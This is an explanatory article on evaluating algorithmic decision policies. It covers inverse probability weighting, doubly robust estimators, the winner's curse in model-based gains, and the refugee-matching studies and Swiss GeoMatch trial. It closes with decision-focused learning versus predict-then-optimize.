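*Model-free evaluation* uses only observed outcomes. Its most common form, *inverse probability weighting*, keeps only the people who received what the new policy would have chosen for them. Each person counts 1/p times, where p was their probability of receiving it. Suppose an employment office tossed a coin for each of four people to decide which of two courses they took, and an analyst now proposes a policy for matching people to courses.

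| Person | Course taken | Course under the new policy | Found a job | Weight | Model's prediction under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Welding | Welding | Yes | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | Coding | Welding | Yes | 0 | 60% |
| 3 | Coding | Coding | No | 2 | 70% |
| 4 | Welding | Coding | No | 0 | 70% |

The model-based estimate of the new policy's employment rate is the average prediction, 70%. The model-free estimate is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0)/4, or 50%. It ignores persons 2 and 4 because nobody knows how they would have done on the other course. Each person has a probability p of being counted and is counted 1/p times when that happens, which averages to once per person. This makes the estimate right on average without any model of outcomes, provided that the probabilities are correct and above zero, and that the policy was chosen without using data from the people in the test.

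The method's weakness is its high variance. If all four people had taken the recommended course and found jobs, the estimate would have been 200%. The variance grows with the number of options. Suppose 40% of people find jobs whichever course they take. With 1,000 people and two equally likely courses, the estimate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. With 50 equally likely courses, only about 20 people take the course the policy recommends, each counts 50 times, and the standard error is 14 points. Bastani and colleagues found that under somewhat unusual conditions, adding people to the test can weaken the evidence for the policy with the best expected outcome.

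Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two methods. Their *doubly robust* estimator starts with the model's average prediction and corrects it using the weighted prediction errors for the people who match:

average prediction + average of [weight × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)].

In the example, the prediction was 20 points too low for person 1 and 70 points too high for person 3. The estimate is 70% + (2 × 20 − 2 × 70)/4 = 45%.

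The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are correct. If both are wrong, its bias is the average product of the two errors. Suppose the true employment rate is 40%, the model's predictions are 10 points too high, and the true probabilities are 10% lower than the analyst assumes. The model-based estimate is then off by 10 points, the model-free estimate by 4 and the doubly robust estimate by 1.

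Dudík and colleagues tested all three on nine public classification datasets with a known correct answer for every case. They hid all but one randomly chosen outcome per case and estimated a policy's error rate from what remained. A linear model's estimates had a large bias. The other two methods were unbiased, and the doubly robust one varied less. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives a reason for the model's poor results. Analysts typically fit a model without knowing which policy it will be used to judge, so it may be accurate mainly for decisions the new policy would rarely make.

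### A close fit and a worthless recommendation

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* gives an extreme example of this problem, with unlimited data and no noise. The treatment is a number t between 0 and 1, such as a dose. Its benefit rises linearly from zero to a peak of y_max at t0, then falls linearly to zero at t = 1. Past doses were random and evenly spread over the whole range.

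The analyst fits a straight line through the origin. Its least-squares slope is the average of dose times benefit, divided by the average squared dose:

[(1 + t0) · y_max / 6] / (1/3) = (1 + t0) · y_max / 2.

Since the line always rises, the modelled optimum is the full dose, t = 1, and its predicted benefit equals the slope. Its true benefit is zero. If y_max is 100, the results for three positions of the peak are:

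| Peak (t0) | Typical error on past doses | Share of variation explained | Predicted benefit of the full dose | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 61% | 95 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 5.8 | 96% | 99.5 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 1.8 | 99.6% | 99.95 | 0 |

As the peak moves towards 1, the average error shrinks to zero but the disappointment grows slightly. Random doses have an average benefit of 50, so with the peak at 0.99 the model predicts that switching everyone from random doses to the full dose would gain 49.5, when it would actually lose 50. According to the model, drawing a dose at random from the top tenth would give 5 units less benefit than the full dose. It would actually give 91 more, because most of those doses lie below the peak.

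Few real treatments collapse this suddenly. The example needs the collapse because it has only one dimension, where a model that fits well can make few large errors. A policy that matches many kinds of people to many treatments has far more rare combinations for which the model can be badly wrong.

Extrapolation can cause the same problem in real pricing decisions. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, worked with the recruiting website ZipRecruiter, which showed new business customers random monthly prices of up to $399. A model fitted to the customers' decisions then recommended a price for each of them, ranging from $126 to $6,292. About a quarter of these prices were higher than any in the experiment. Dubé and Misra point out that a standard random forest, which averages many decision trees, would have predicted the same chance of a sale at every price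 from $399 upwards, and so would have recommended infinite prices for some customers.

ZipRecruiter's managers capped the prices at $499. According to the model, the cap reduced expected revenue from $46.57 to $42.21 per customer. In a second experiment with new customers, the capped prices brought in $41.59 per customer, close to the $41.05 the model predicted for that group. So a model-based forecast can be right when the policy stays near the data. Nobody tested the uncapped prices, and the modelled cost of the cap, $4.36 per customer, depends on how people would respond to prices no customer had seen.

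### An effect split between two cities

The straight line fails because it is misspecified, meaning that no straight line can follow a curve that rises and then falls. More flexible models can avoid this, but they need *regularization*, a penalty on complicated or extreme solutions that stops them from fitting noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* shows that regularization can also produce a false gain, even when the correct model is among those the analyst could have fitted.

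Suppose an agency randomly assigns newcomers to city A or city B, but sends 99% to B because A has little room. Each newcomer has a language score with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. An extra point raises weekly earnings by $100 in either city, so no placement policy can improve average earnings. The analyst's model has one coefficient for the city, one for the effect of language everywhere (correctly $100) and one for its additional effect in B (correctly $0).

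Because almost everyone lives in B, the data contain little information about how to divide the $100 between these two coefficients. *Ridge regression*, a standard form of regularization, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. That sum is 100² + 0² = 10,000 for the correct division and 50² + 50² = 5,000 for an even one, so ridge regression estimates both coefficients at close to $50.

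The predictions are still right for people in B. But for someone with a score of −1, the model predicts earnings $100 below average in B and only $50 below average in A, so moving to A seems to gain $50. The best policy according to the model sends everyone with a below-average score to A. The model predicts an average gain of 100/(2√(2π)), or about $20 a week, over all newcomers, but the true gain is zero.

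The model's typical error on past placements is $5, because it is wrong only for the 1% of people in A. The new policy sends half of all newcomers to A, which raises the typical error to $35.

The size of the false gain depends on the penalty relative to the share of people in A. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of squared coefficient, the split is about $50 and $45. With a penalty of 0.001, it is $92 and $8, and the predicted gain falls to about $3. If the share in A stayed fixed as the data grew, an analyst could keep weakening the penalty until the false gain disappeared. The proof avoids this by making A rarer as the data grow. Similar conditions are plausible in practice, because a model with hundreds of features usually needs much more regularization than one with three, and some combinations of features will always be rare.

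The model can also underestimate the gain. Suppose language skills affect earnings only in B. The data would look almost the same, and ridge regression would again split the effect evenly. The model would again predict a gain of $20 from the same policy, but the true gain would be $40, because people with low scores would lose nothing in A. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues, in reply to a simulation of refugee placement from the same 2026 paper, that a regularized model may detect enough of the differences between places to make good assignments while underestimating their size.

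If the two possibilities were equally likely, a prediction of $20 would be right on average, as a posterior mean is when the prior is correct. The two-city example therefore proves that a model that looks excellent can predict a gain that doesn't exist, but not that regularized models usually exaggerate.

### Why the usual checks miss the error

The 2026 paper surveyed articles in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 to find out how researchers defend model-based figures. A keyword search found 875 articles. The language model GPT-5.2, guided by 39 hand-labeled examples, screened their titles and abstracts for studies that fitted a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. It picked out 111 possible cases. The survey team read only these in full and confirmed 55, so the count omits any relevant article that GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected.

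Of the 55 articles, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of those evaluated the policy with the same model used to choose it. Many gave no justification. Only five of the 53 tried to correct for the winner's curse, and none of the nine that reported confidence intervals adjusted them for the effect of optimization. Two thirds used simple models such as linear or logistic regression, so the practice isn't confined to complex machine learning.

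The table lists the main defenses, how many of the 53 articles relied on each, and why it fails in the examples. (*Calibrated* predictions match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of a job find one.)

| Defense | Articles | Why the false gain survives |
|---|---|---|
| The predictions are accurate | 25 | Few past cases are near the full dose or in city A, so large errors there hardly change the average |
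| The results are stable | 19 | Refitting on new samples gives the same line or the same even split |
| The predictions are calibrated | 7 | Predictions can be right on average for past cases and wrong for the new policy's cases |
| A second model, trained on separate data, evaluates the policy | 4 | The second model has the same bias as the first |
| Past decisions were random | 0 | Randomization makes groups comparable, but it can't bend a straight line or put more people in A |

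Accuracy, calibration and stability describe how the model behaves across past decisions. The reported gain depends on its errors for the decisions that the *new* policy makes. If R(x, t) is the model's error for a person with characteristics x under treatment t, and the policy π chooses π(x), then on average

model-based estimate = true value + average of R(x, π(x)).

R can average zero over past decisions and still be large and positive over the new ones, because the optimizer favors treatments with high predictions. Training a second model on separate data removes the part of this error that comes from noise, but not the part that both models share.

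Randomized data are still valuable because they supply the probabilities that model-free evaluation needs. In the dose example, an analyst with 10,000 past patients could look at the 100 or so who received more than 0.99 of the full dose. With the peak at 0.99, their average benefit would be about 50, and the benefit would fall towards zero at the highest doses. The model predicts a benefit of more than 98 for all of them.

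The survey doesn't establish that the 53 reported gains are false. None of the articles used data from a randomized trial, and almost all relied on records of ordinary decisions, for which the true probabilities are often unknown, so a model may have seemed the only option. *The Winner's Curse in Data-Driven Decision-Making* (Xu, Thomadsen and Zhang, 2025) finds that the curse is large enough to matter economically in realistic marketing problems, including targeted offers and choosing which products to stock. A correction based on resampling the data worked in most of these settings, but resampling alone can't reveal a bias that recurs in every sample.

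### Why medium-sized datasets are the worst case

With enough data, a model-free check would expose the false gain in the two-city example. Suppose luck also makes weekly earnings vary, with a standard deviation of $100. The precision of the check then depends mostly on the few people with below-average scores whom the agency happened to place in A.

| People in the data | Below-average scores, placed in A | Standard error of the model-free gain |
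|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 5 | $31 |
| 10,000 | about 50 | $10 |
| 1,000,000 | about 5,000 | $1 |

With a million people, the check easily distinguishes a gain of zero from one of $20. With very small datasets, models tend to be visibly unstable, which discourages analysts from trusting them. The problem arises at sizes in between, such as 10,000 people, where a regularized model can predict well, hardly change when refitted, and show a gain of about $20. The model-free estimate has a margin of error of about $20 either way, so it often can't rule out a gain of that size. A doubly robust estimate helps only a little. Even with a perfect model of earnings, its standard error would be $7, because it still depends on random variation in the earnings of about 50 people.

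*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* argues that many important decisions fall into this middle range. For these decisions, a precise but biased figure is likely to look more persuasive than an unbiased one with a wide margin of error.

A new experiment would settle the question much faster than more records of the same kind. If the agency placed 5,000 newcomers under the new policy and 5,000 the old way, about 2,500 people with below-average scores would go to A under the new policy, and the standard error of the gain would drop to about $3. ZipRecruiter's second experiment tested prices this way. But the agency would have to find room for those 2,500 people in A, which has little, to test a gain that may not exist.

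## Did the promised gains from refugee matching survive a check without the model?

The example of newcomers in two cities simplifies a real proposal. *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) suggested using past records to decide where in a country each refugee should settle. American agencies mostly placed refugees without family ties wherever a local office had room. Switzerland assigned refugees to its 26 cantons at random, in proportion to each canton's population.

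A separate model for each location predicts a refugee's chance of finding work there from characteristics such as age, language and country of origin. Families stay together, so the method combines their members' predictions into the chance that at least one finds work. If two adults in a family have independent chances of 30% and 40% in some city, the family's chance there is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%. An optimizer then assigns families to locations to maximize the average of these family chances, without sending any location more families than it actually received.

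Because of these limits, the method can't send everyone to the city with the most jobs, and it gains only if the choice of city matters more for some refugees than for others. Suppose two cities have one place each. One refugee has a 50% chance of work in city A and 30% in city B, and another has 40% and 20%. Either way of placing them gives an average total of 0.7 jobs. But if the second refugee's chance in B were 35%, sending the first to A and the second to B would give 0.85. Bansak and colleagues found such differences in Switzerland, where speaking French helped refugees more in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones.

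They tested the method on refugees who had already arrived and whom the authorities could have sent anywhere.

| | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age refugees in the records | 33,782 | 22,159 |
| Refugees in the test | 919 | 888 |
| Measure of success | Employed 90 days after arrival | Employed at the end of the third calendar year |
| Actual employment rate | 34% | 15% |
| Predicted rate under the new assignment | 48% | 26% |
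| Predicted gain | 41% | 73% |

The predicted rates came from the same models that were used to choose the placements. Bansak and colleagues noted that the method should ideally be tested in a randomized trial.

### A simulation with nothing to gain

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* asked what this kind of evaluation would report if matching were useless. Its simulated refugees resembled the American ones, and it had 43 locations of realistic sizes. Each refugee's chance of finding work was

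½ × (personal effect) + ½ × (location effect).

The expected number of jobs is therefore half the sum of the personal effects plus half the sum of the location effects over all filled places. Neither sum depends on who goes where, so when every place is filled, no assignment can do better than a random one. Each run trained a model on 33,000 past refugees and used it to place 1,000 new ones. The simulation evaluated 250 such assignments for each type of model.

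The 2018 method predicted a gain of around 60%, but moderate prediction errors are enough to produce a gain of that size. Suppose the predictions for 43 equally large locations have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The optimizer can send nearly everyone to the location where their chance of employment is most overestimated, by 22 points on average. That is almost two thirds of an employment rate of 34%.

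The simulation compared three types of model and repeated a check that Ahani and colleagues used in 2021 for a similar American tool, which had predicted gains of 20% to 40%. The check, a *bootstrap*, refits the model to many random resamples of the training data and uses each refitted model to evaluate the original assignment.

| Model | False gain according to the original model | False gain according to the refitted models |
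|---|---|---|
| One regression with a penalty on complexity (LASSO), as in Ahani and colleagues' tool | Moderate | At least as large |
| "Honest" random forests, one per location, which use separate data to build each tree and to make its predictions | Moderate | Mostly gone |
| Boosted trees, one model per location, as in the 2018 method | Extreme | Smaller, but still large |

The regression is stable but has the wrong form, so it makes much the same errors on every resample. The boosted trees vary more, but each resample shares many refugees with the original data, and so shares some of its chance variation. The ranking of the models isn't a reliable guide to which one to use, because under other settings the regression and the forests had larger biases than the boosted trees. The bootstrap check on the forests was also sometimes badly wrong in either direction under those settings.

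Inverse probability weighting, which counts only refugees whose actual location matches the new assignment, was right on average but varied too much to be useful. With 43 locations, 1,000 refugees and an employment rate of 34%, its standard error is roughly 12 percentage points, so it could not reliably distinguish the 14-point gain predicted for the United States from no gain.

The paper says that its simulations don't prove the real policies ineffective. They show that a large predicted gain is weak evidence, since the method can predict one even when matching has no effect. But the false gain of 60% was larger than the 41% predicted from the real American records. If the real models had been as error-prone as the simulated ones, they should have predicted about 60% or more even if matching was useless. The real models were therefore probably less noisy, so we can't use the simulation to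 estimate how much of the 41% was false.

### The same assignments, checked against real outcomes

Before publishing their argument, the critics sent it to the 2018 team, which began work on model-free estimates. In their reply of May 2026, Bansak and colleagues reused the 2018 study's predictions and assignments for four quarters of American arrivals, 33.7% of whom had found work. They also built new models for everyone the agency had placed freely in 2016, whose employment rate was 34.2%. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

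| | 2018 assignments | 2018 models, small locations pooled | New models | New models, small locations pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own prediction | 13.2 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |
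| Doubly robust, local variant | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 14.7 (5.1 to 24.3) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) | 10.1 (2.7 to 17.5) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence the winner's curse produced the original gains. They repeated the analysis with estimated placement probabilities, and with the new models assigning families one at a time as they arrived. Across all ten versions, all 30 estimates that used real outcomes were positive, and 21 were higher than the model predicted. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the versions reuse the same outcomes and the two datasets share nine months of arrivals.

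The local variant, which usually has the narrowest intervals in the table, also relies on the model in some locations. It replaces each location's historical share of refugees with the share of people sent there by the new assignment who actually went there. If none of them did, it uses the model's prediction without correction. This can easily happen in small locations. A location that takes 1% of 1,000 refugees receives ten under the new assignment, and on average only 0.1 of those ten actually went there. The interval formula also counts only refugees whose new and actual locations match, so it adds no uncertainty for a location with no matches.

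Pooling treats all locations with less than 1% of placements as one, and divides the refugees sent there among them at random. This changes the assignment as well as the evaluation. It is a form of mild optimization, because it stops the optimizer from choosing among the places with the least data. According to the 2018 models, pooling lowers the gain by 0.7 points, but the three estimates that use real outcomes rose by 3.5 to 5 points. With the new models, two of those three estimates fell. All these changes are small compared with the margins of error, so pooling could either raise or lower the true gain.

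Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularization kept the real models from overestimating the gains. Their boosted trees limited the size of each tree, gave each one little influence and trained it on a random part of the data, all of which can pull high predictions down. The new models used Bayesian averaging over many trees, which gives posterior means that selection doesn't bias if the prior is reasonable. They also used one shared model for the small locations. The true gain can then exceed the prediction, as in the two-city example. This explanation is plausible, but the simulation's boosted trees had the same general design and still badly overestimated the gains, so the outcome must depend on how strongly a model is regularized and how large the real differences are.

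The estimates make it unlikely that the whole American gain was an illusion, provided that the agency's placements were unrelated to refugees' prospects, as Bansak and colleagues concluded from the data and from talking to its staff. But the size of the gain remains very uncertain. A true gain of either half or one and a half times the predicted 13.2 points would fit all three intervals for the original assignments. On the doubly robust estimate, the interval for the disappointment runs from −10.4 to 17.7 points.

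A positive average gain could also hide losses for some groups of arrivals. Lee (2025), in *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes*, argues that matching some groups on predictions would have led to fewer jobs than the agency's own placements did. Lee's remedy makes the smallest change to a past group's predictions that guarantees the best matching under the new predictions does no worse than the agency did. A second model learns to make similar changes for future groups. In experiments with synthetic data, this made harmful assignments less likely.

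A randomized trial would estimate the gain far more precisely than inverse probability weighting on the 2018 assignments, which had a standard error of 7 percentage points. With 1,000 refugees in each arm and an employment rate of about a third, the trial's standard error would be about 2 points.

### The first results from a trial

The 2018 team turned its method into GeoMatch, a tool that recommends a location and leaves the decision to a placement officer. Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch*, a project description written before any results were available, mentions pilots in Switzerland since 2020 and the United States since 2023, each with a randomized trial under way. A Dutch pilot began in 2021 and entered a trial phase in 2025. In *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) examined official documents about the Dutch pilot. Their objection, which higher average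 employment wouldn't answer, is that the tool puts total employment ahead of individual opportunities and makes placements harder to contest.

The Swiss trial's results came out in September 2026. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how the migration authority randomly gave about 2,000 cases (families or single refugees) either GeoMatch's recommendation or one drawn at random under the usual rules. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which kind it was, and officers followed 97% of the recommendations. The two arms had separate but identical sets of places, so GeoMatch couldn't do better by sending more people to cantons with more jobs.

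| Outcome | Control group | Effect, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of months employed over three years, all cases | 22.3% | 2.2 (0.05 to 4.33) |
| The same, cases placed in 2022–2023 | 22.3% | 3.9 (1.11 to 6.68) |
| Any adult in the case employed after 36 months, all cases | 47.7% | 5.2 (1.10 to 9.25) |

The first row shows the outcome the team chose in advance, and its interval only just excludes zero. The team had not planned to report 2022–2023 separately, although it warned in its analysis plan that the pandemic might make the predictions less accurate. Although the two arms had separate places, refugees in them could still compete for the same jobs. If some of those helped by GeoMatch took jobs that refugees in the control group would otherwise have had, the trial overstates the benefit.

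In the trial, GeoMatch raised an adult's chance of having a job after three years by 4.6 percentage points, or about 10%. The 2018 prediction for Switzerland was much larger, at 11 points, or 73%, in the third year. Selection can't explain the whole difference, because the trial tested a more restricted version of the method. The 2018 test fixed only the number of cases per canton, while the trial also had to balance nationalities across cantons, which ruled out many promising matches. GeoMatch could fill only half of the places, and had to do so as cases arrived. The Swiss register had no data on education, work experience or local language skills. The employment rate without GeoMatch was also about three times as high as in the 2018 test, so the same gain in points would be a much smaller percentage.

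Even this smaller gain seems well worth having. Bansak and colleagues estimate that each adult worked 0.7 months more over three years, which gained the state about 1,350 Swiss francs through lower support payments and extra taxes, compared with an assumed running cost of 50 francs. The estimate leaves out the cost of developing the tool.

The trial also gives some evidence on whether choosing the very top of the ranking matters. GeoMatch ranked all 26 cantons for each refugee and mostly recommended ones near the top. For refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, actual employment was about the same throughout the upper half of the ranking. The model still predicted a gain for these refugees, but the trial found no clear effect. Drawing a canton at random from the upper half would probably have reduced their employment very little. For those placed in 2022 and 2023, employment kept rising all the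 way to the top, so fewer of them would have found work under the same random draw.

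## Does it help to train the predictor on the decision?

GeoMatch fits models for accuracy, then optimizes with their predictions. Operations researchers call this two-stage method *predict-then-optimize*. The most accurate model doesn't always lead to the best decisions, because only some prediction errors change the decision. *Decision-focused learning* instead chooses the model's parameters to get the best decisions from its predictions.

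Suppose a driver chooses between two roads. Road A gives a loss of 0 when the traffic load x is below 0.9, but above that it jams and gives a loss of 10. Road B always gives a loss of 1. The load is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the driver knows it before setting out. The best rule is to take A below 0.9 and B above, which gives an average loss of 0.1.

Fitting a straight line to A's cost by least squares gives 5.4x − 1.7. The jams pull up the right-hand end of the line, so it reaches 1, the cost of B, at x = 0.5. A driver who follows the line switches to B there and incurs a cost of 1 on half of all trips, an average of 0.5. The predicted average is only 0.325, because the line gives A a negative cost at light loads. For costs, disappointment is the true figure minus the predicted one, here 0.175. A line that reached 1 at x = 0.9 would fit the data worse but would cut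 the average cost to 0.1, the lowest possible, so the regret from using the least-squares line is 0.4.

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial, uses a similar two-road example. It adds that trips with loads near the correct switching point are the most useful to record, because elsewhere the right choice is already clear.

### Measuring the decision instead of the prediction

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, gave the standard definition for problems with linear costs. Let c be the list of true costs, one per road, and ĉ the list of predicted costs. A decision w lists how much the driver uses each road, so its cost is cᵀw, the sum of each road's cost times its use. Let w(c) be the best decision when the costs are c. The *decision loss* of a prediction is then

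cᵀw(ĉ) − cᵀw(c).

This measures regret against the best decision for the costs that actually occurred. At x = 0.6, for example, A is free, but the least-squares line predicts a cost of 1.54, so the driver takes B and the loss is 1.

To calculate this loss directly, the analyst needs to know how every option would have turned out, including those nobody chose. Traffic sensors can record travel times on roads a driver didn't take, but hospital records show only how patients did on the treatment they received.

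Liu proves that the prediction error limits the decision loss. With two roads, the loss can't exceed the error for A plus the error for B. Predictions therefore guarantee good decisions if they are accurate in *every* case, but not if they only have a low average error, as the full-dose example showed.

The decision loss is hard to minimize. Most machine-learning models learn by *gradient descent*, in which a program calculates how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter and then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. But a tiny change in the line for road A usually leaves every recorded trip on the same road, so the loss doesn't change. If the line's crossing point moves past a recorded trip, the loss jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no direction in which to move the parameters. The same happens in larger linear problems,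 because the optimizer chooses among a finite number of candidate decisions, and its choice doesn't change until the predicted costs change enough.

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace the decision loss with a *surrogate*, a similar function that is easier to minimize. They call it SPO+, after the initials of their title:

max over all w of (c − 2ĉ)ᵀw + 2ĉᵀw(c) − cᵀw(c).

The surrogate loss is never smaller than the decision loss. The true cost of the chosen decision, cᵀw(ĉ), equals (c − 2ĉ)ᵀw(ĉ) + 2ĉᵀw(ĉ). Replacing the first term with its maximum over all decisions never lowers the total. Replacing w(ĉ) with w(c) in the second term never lowers it either, because no decision has a lower predicted cost than w(ĉ). The resulting function is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest.

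In each training step, the program finds the best decision for the costs 2ĉ − c, which are the true costs plus twice the prediction errors. If this is also the best decision for the true costs, the predictions stay the same. Otherwise the program lowers the predicted costs of the roads the driver should have used and raises those of the roads wrongly chosen. In the example, where B's cost is known, this pushes the prediction for A below 0.5 on trips when A is free and above 5.5 on trips when it is jammed, the midpoints between A's true cost and B's. A prediction of 0.8 on a free trip still leads to the right road, but training pushes it down because it is too close to B's cost.

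### Better decisions, but not better forecasts

Decision-focused training can remove the regret in the road example, but it doesn't necessarily make the predicted cost more accurate. Every rising line that crosses 1 at x = 0.9 leads to the same decisions, and so has the same decision loss. The table compares the least-squares line with two lines through that point. The flatter one is the most accurate line through that point, and the steeper one has the same slope as the least-squares line.

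| Line for road A | Typical error | Driver switches to B at | Predicted average cost | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4x − 1.7 (least squares) | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.5 |
| 1.85x − 0.66 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 5.4x − 3.86 | 3.4 | 0.9 | −1.19 | 0.1 |

With the flatter line, the driver does better than predicted. With the steeper one, the disappointment is 1.29, more than seven times that of the least-squares line, even though the decisions are perfect. In general, multiplying all the predicted costs by the same positive number doesn't change the decision loss, so the loss doesn't measure whether the predicted total is right.

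The SPO+ surrogate does respond to the size of the predictions, but here that makes matters worse. A steeper line comes closer to staying below 0.5 until x = 0.9 and above 5.5 afterwards, so minimizing the surrogate leads to an almost vertical line that predicts enormous negative costs for A at light loads. If the analyst caps the slope at 25, the best SPO+ line switches roads at 0.82, and the true average cost is 0.18 while the predicted one is −7.4. Elmachtoub and Grigas note that mixing some squared error into the loss can prevent such odd-looking lines.

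They also prove that minimizing SPO+ gives the average costs as predictions, and therefore the right decisions, if the model can represent any relationship, the data are unlimited, and the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around an average with a single best decision. Least squares also finds the average costs, and it doesn't need the symmetry. The road example doesn't meet the first condition because a straight line can't follow a jump.

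Wrong predictions also distort estimates of how much is lost by optimizing less hard. Suppose the driver tosses a coin on every trip. The average loss is then 1, which is 0.9 more than under the best rule. The flatter line predicts an increase of only 0.38, and the steeper line predicts 1.11, so a model trained on decisions can understate or overstate the extra loss from a milder rule. The least-squares line predicts that the coin toss would add 0.675 to the loss from its own recommended rule, when the true increase is 0.5.

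The predictions also matter if the problem changes. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) say in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that one advantage of the two-stage method is that people can read its output as a forecast and ask what would happen under other constraints. Suppose the price of road B rises to 2. The best rule still switches at 0.9, but both decision-focused lines now stay below B's price at every load, so a driver who follows either one never leaves A and pays 1 on average. The least-squares line reaches 2 at x = 0.69, and a driver who follows it pays 0.63 on average. The decision-focused lines would need retraining for the new price.

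An analyst can avoid relying on the predicted costs by applying the finished rule to new trips and averaging the true costs. The average on the training trips is too low in expectation, because decision-focused training looks for the parameters that minimize it, so the three-step proof for costs applies again. Suppose the records contain 20 trips with random loads, and training puts the switch just above the heaviest load at which A was free. The loss is zero on those 20 trips but averages about 0.05 on new ones.

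Iyengar and colleagues analyze this bias for both two-stage and decision-focused rules, and their Optimizer's Information Criterion can estimate it. Comparing the two methods on the training data is unfair to the two-stage method. If both use the same kind of model and the decision-focused method fully minimizes cost on that data, its cost there can never be higher than the two-stage method's, even if it does worse on new data.

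### When the model is right, and when it is wrong

Training on decisions discards information, because a recorded trip affects the decision loss only through the road the driver would take. Least squares uses the exact cost of every trip. That extra detail helps to estimate the parameters if the model has the right form, but ignoring detail that is irrelevant to the decision can help if the form is wrong.

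Hu and colleagues show how much this can matter in a small example with a correct model. Someone must decide whether to buy or sell one unit of something whose average price, x, is spread evenly between −1 and 1. (At a negative price, the buyer is paid.) Observed prices have random noise with a standard deviation of one. The analyst knows that the price rises one for one with x, but has to estimate where it crosses zero. The two-stage method estimates this by averaging all n observations, and its average regret is 1/(2n). In simulations, the decision-focused method's regret fell more slowly, at a rate of about n^(−2/3). To cut regret to a tenth, the two-stage method needs ten times as much data and the decision-focused method about 32 times as much.

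Hu and colleagues prove that the two-stage method has a similar advantage in linear problems more generally if the model is correct and near-ties between the best decisions are rare enough. If near-ties can be arbitrarily common, the bounds on regret for both methods shrink at the slower rate of 1/√n.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, found the same order for nonlinear costs. With a correct model and enough data, the two-stage method has lower average regret, and its regret is no more likely than the other methods' to exceed any given threshold. This is because maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting the model, is the most precise estimator available in large samples. The order reverses when the model is misspecified. Minimizing the average past cost directly, without any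 model, then does best where that is possible, but it does worst when the model is correct.

Real models are nearly always somewhat wrong, so the intermediate case matters most. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, split the regret into a part that remains however large the sample is, a part that shrinks like 1/√n and a part that shrinks like 1/n. The decision-focused method never has a larger permanent part, and its 1/√n part is zero. The two-stage method can have an advantage only in the 1/n part, and does so when the model is correct or close to it. In that case it also produces very large regrets less often. (*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, a November 2026 paper, tackles large regrets directly by training on the average of the worst ones.)

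For example, suppose the average regret, measured against the best rule the model can produce, is 0.001 + 1/n for the two-stage method and 2/n for the decision-focused method, where n is the number of observations. The two-stage method is then better with fewer than 1,000 observations and worse with more, so a model that is good enough for a small dataset can be too crude for a large one.

*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes the transition in terms of the model's error relative to the noise in the data. The two-stage method has the lowest regret when the error is much smaller than the noise, and the decision-focused method beats it when the error is much larger. When the error and the noise are similar in size, neither method is always better, because the two-stage method has more bias and the decision-focused method has more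 variance. The direction of the error also matters, since some errors hardly affect the decision. In the road example, a model that put the cost of a jam at 20 instead of 10 but had the jump in the right place would not make the decision worse.

Another way to deal with misspecification is to use a more flexible model. If the analyst let the prediction for road A jump once, ordinary least squares would find the jump at 0.9, and both the decisions and the predicted costs would be right. Hu and colleagues tested this idea on the problem of finding the cheapest route through a grid with 40 road segments, using 50 to 1,000 observations. With a correct model, the two-stage method did better than SPO+. With a linear model that was too simple, SPO+ did better, but its regret was still substantial. With a flexible model, the two-stage method did almost as well as with the correct one and again did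 better than SPO+. That last comparison may be slightly biased against SPO+, because an exact solution took too much computation on the larger samples and Hu and colleagues had to use an approximate one.

But flexible models can need a lot of data. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's test on a similar grid, random forests trained for accuracy mostly did worst with 100 observations and caught up with a linear SPO+ model only at 5,000. When the costs were close to linear, SPO+ and least squares did about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead if the data were noisy. In their portfolio test, the model had to be more badly wrong before SPO+ had a clear advantage.

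### Benchmarks and a field trial

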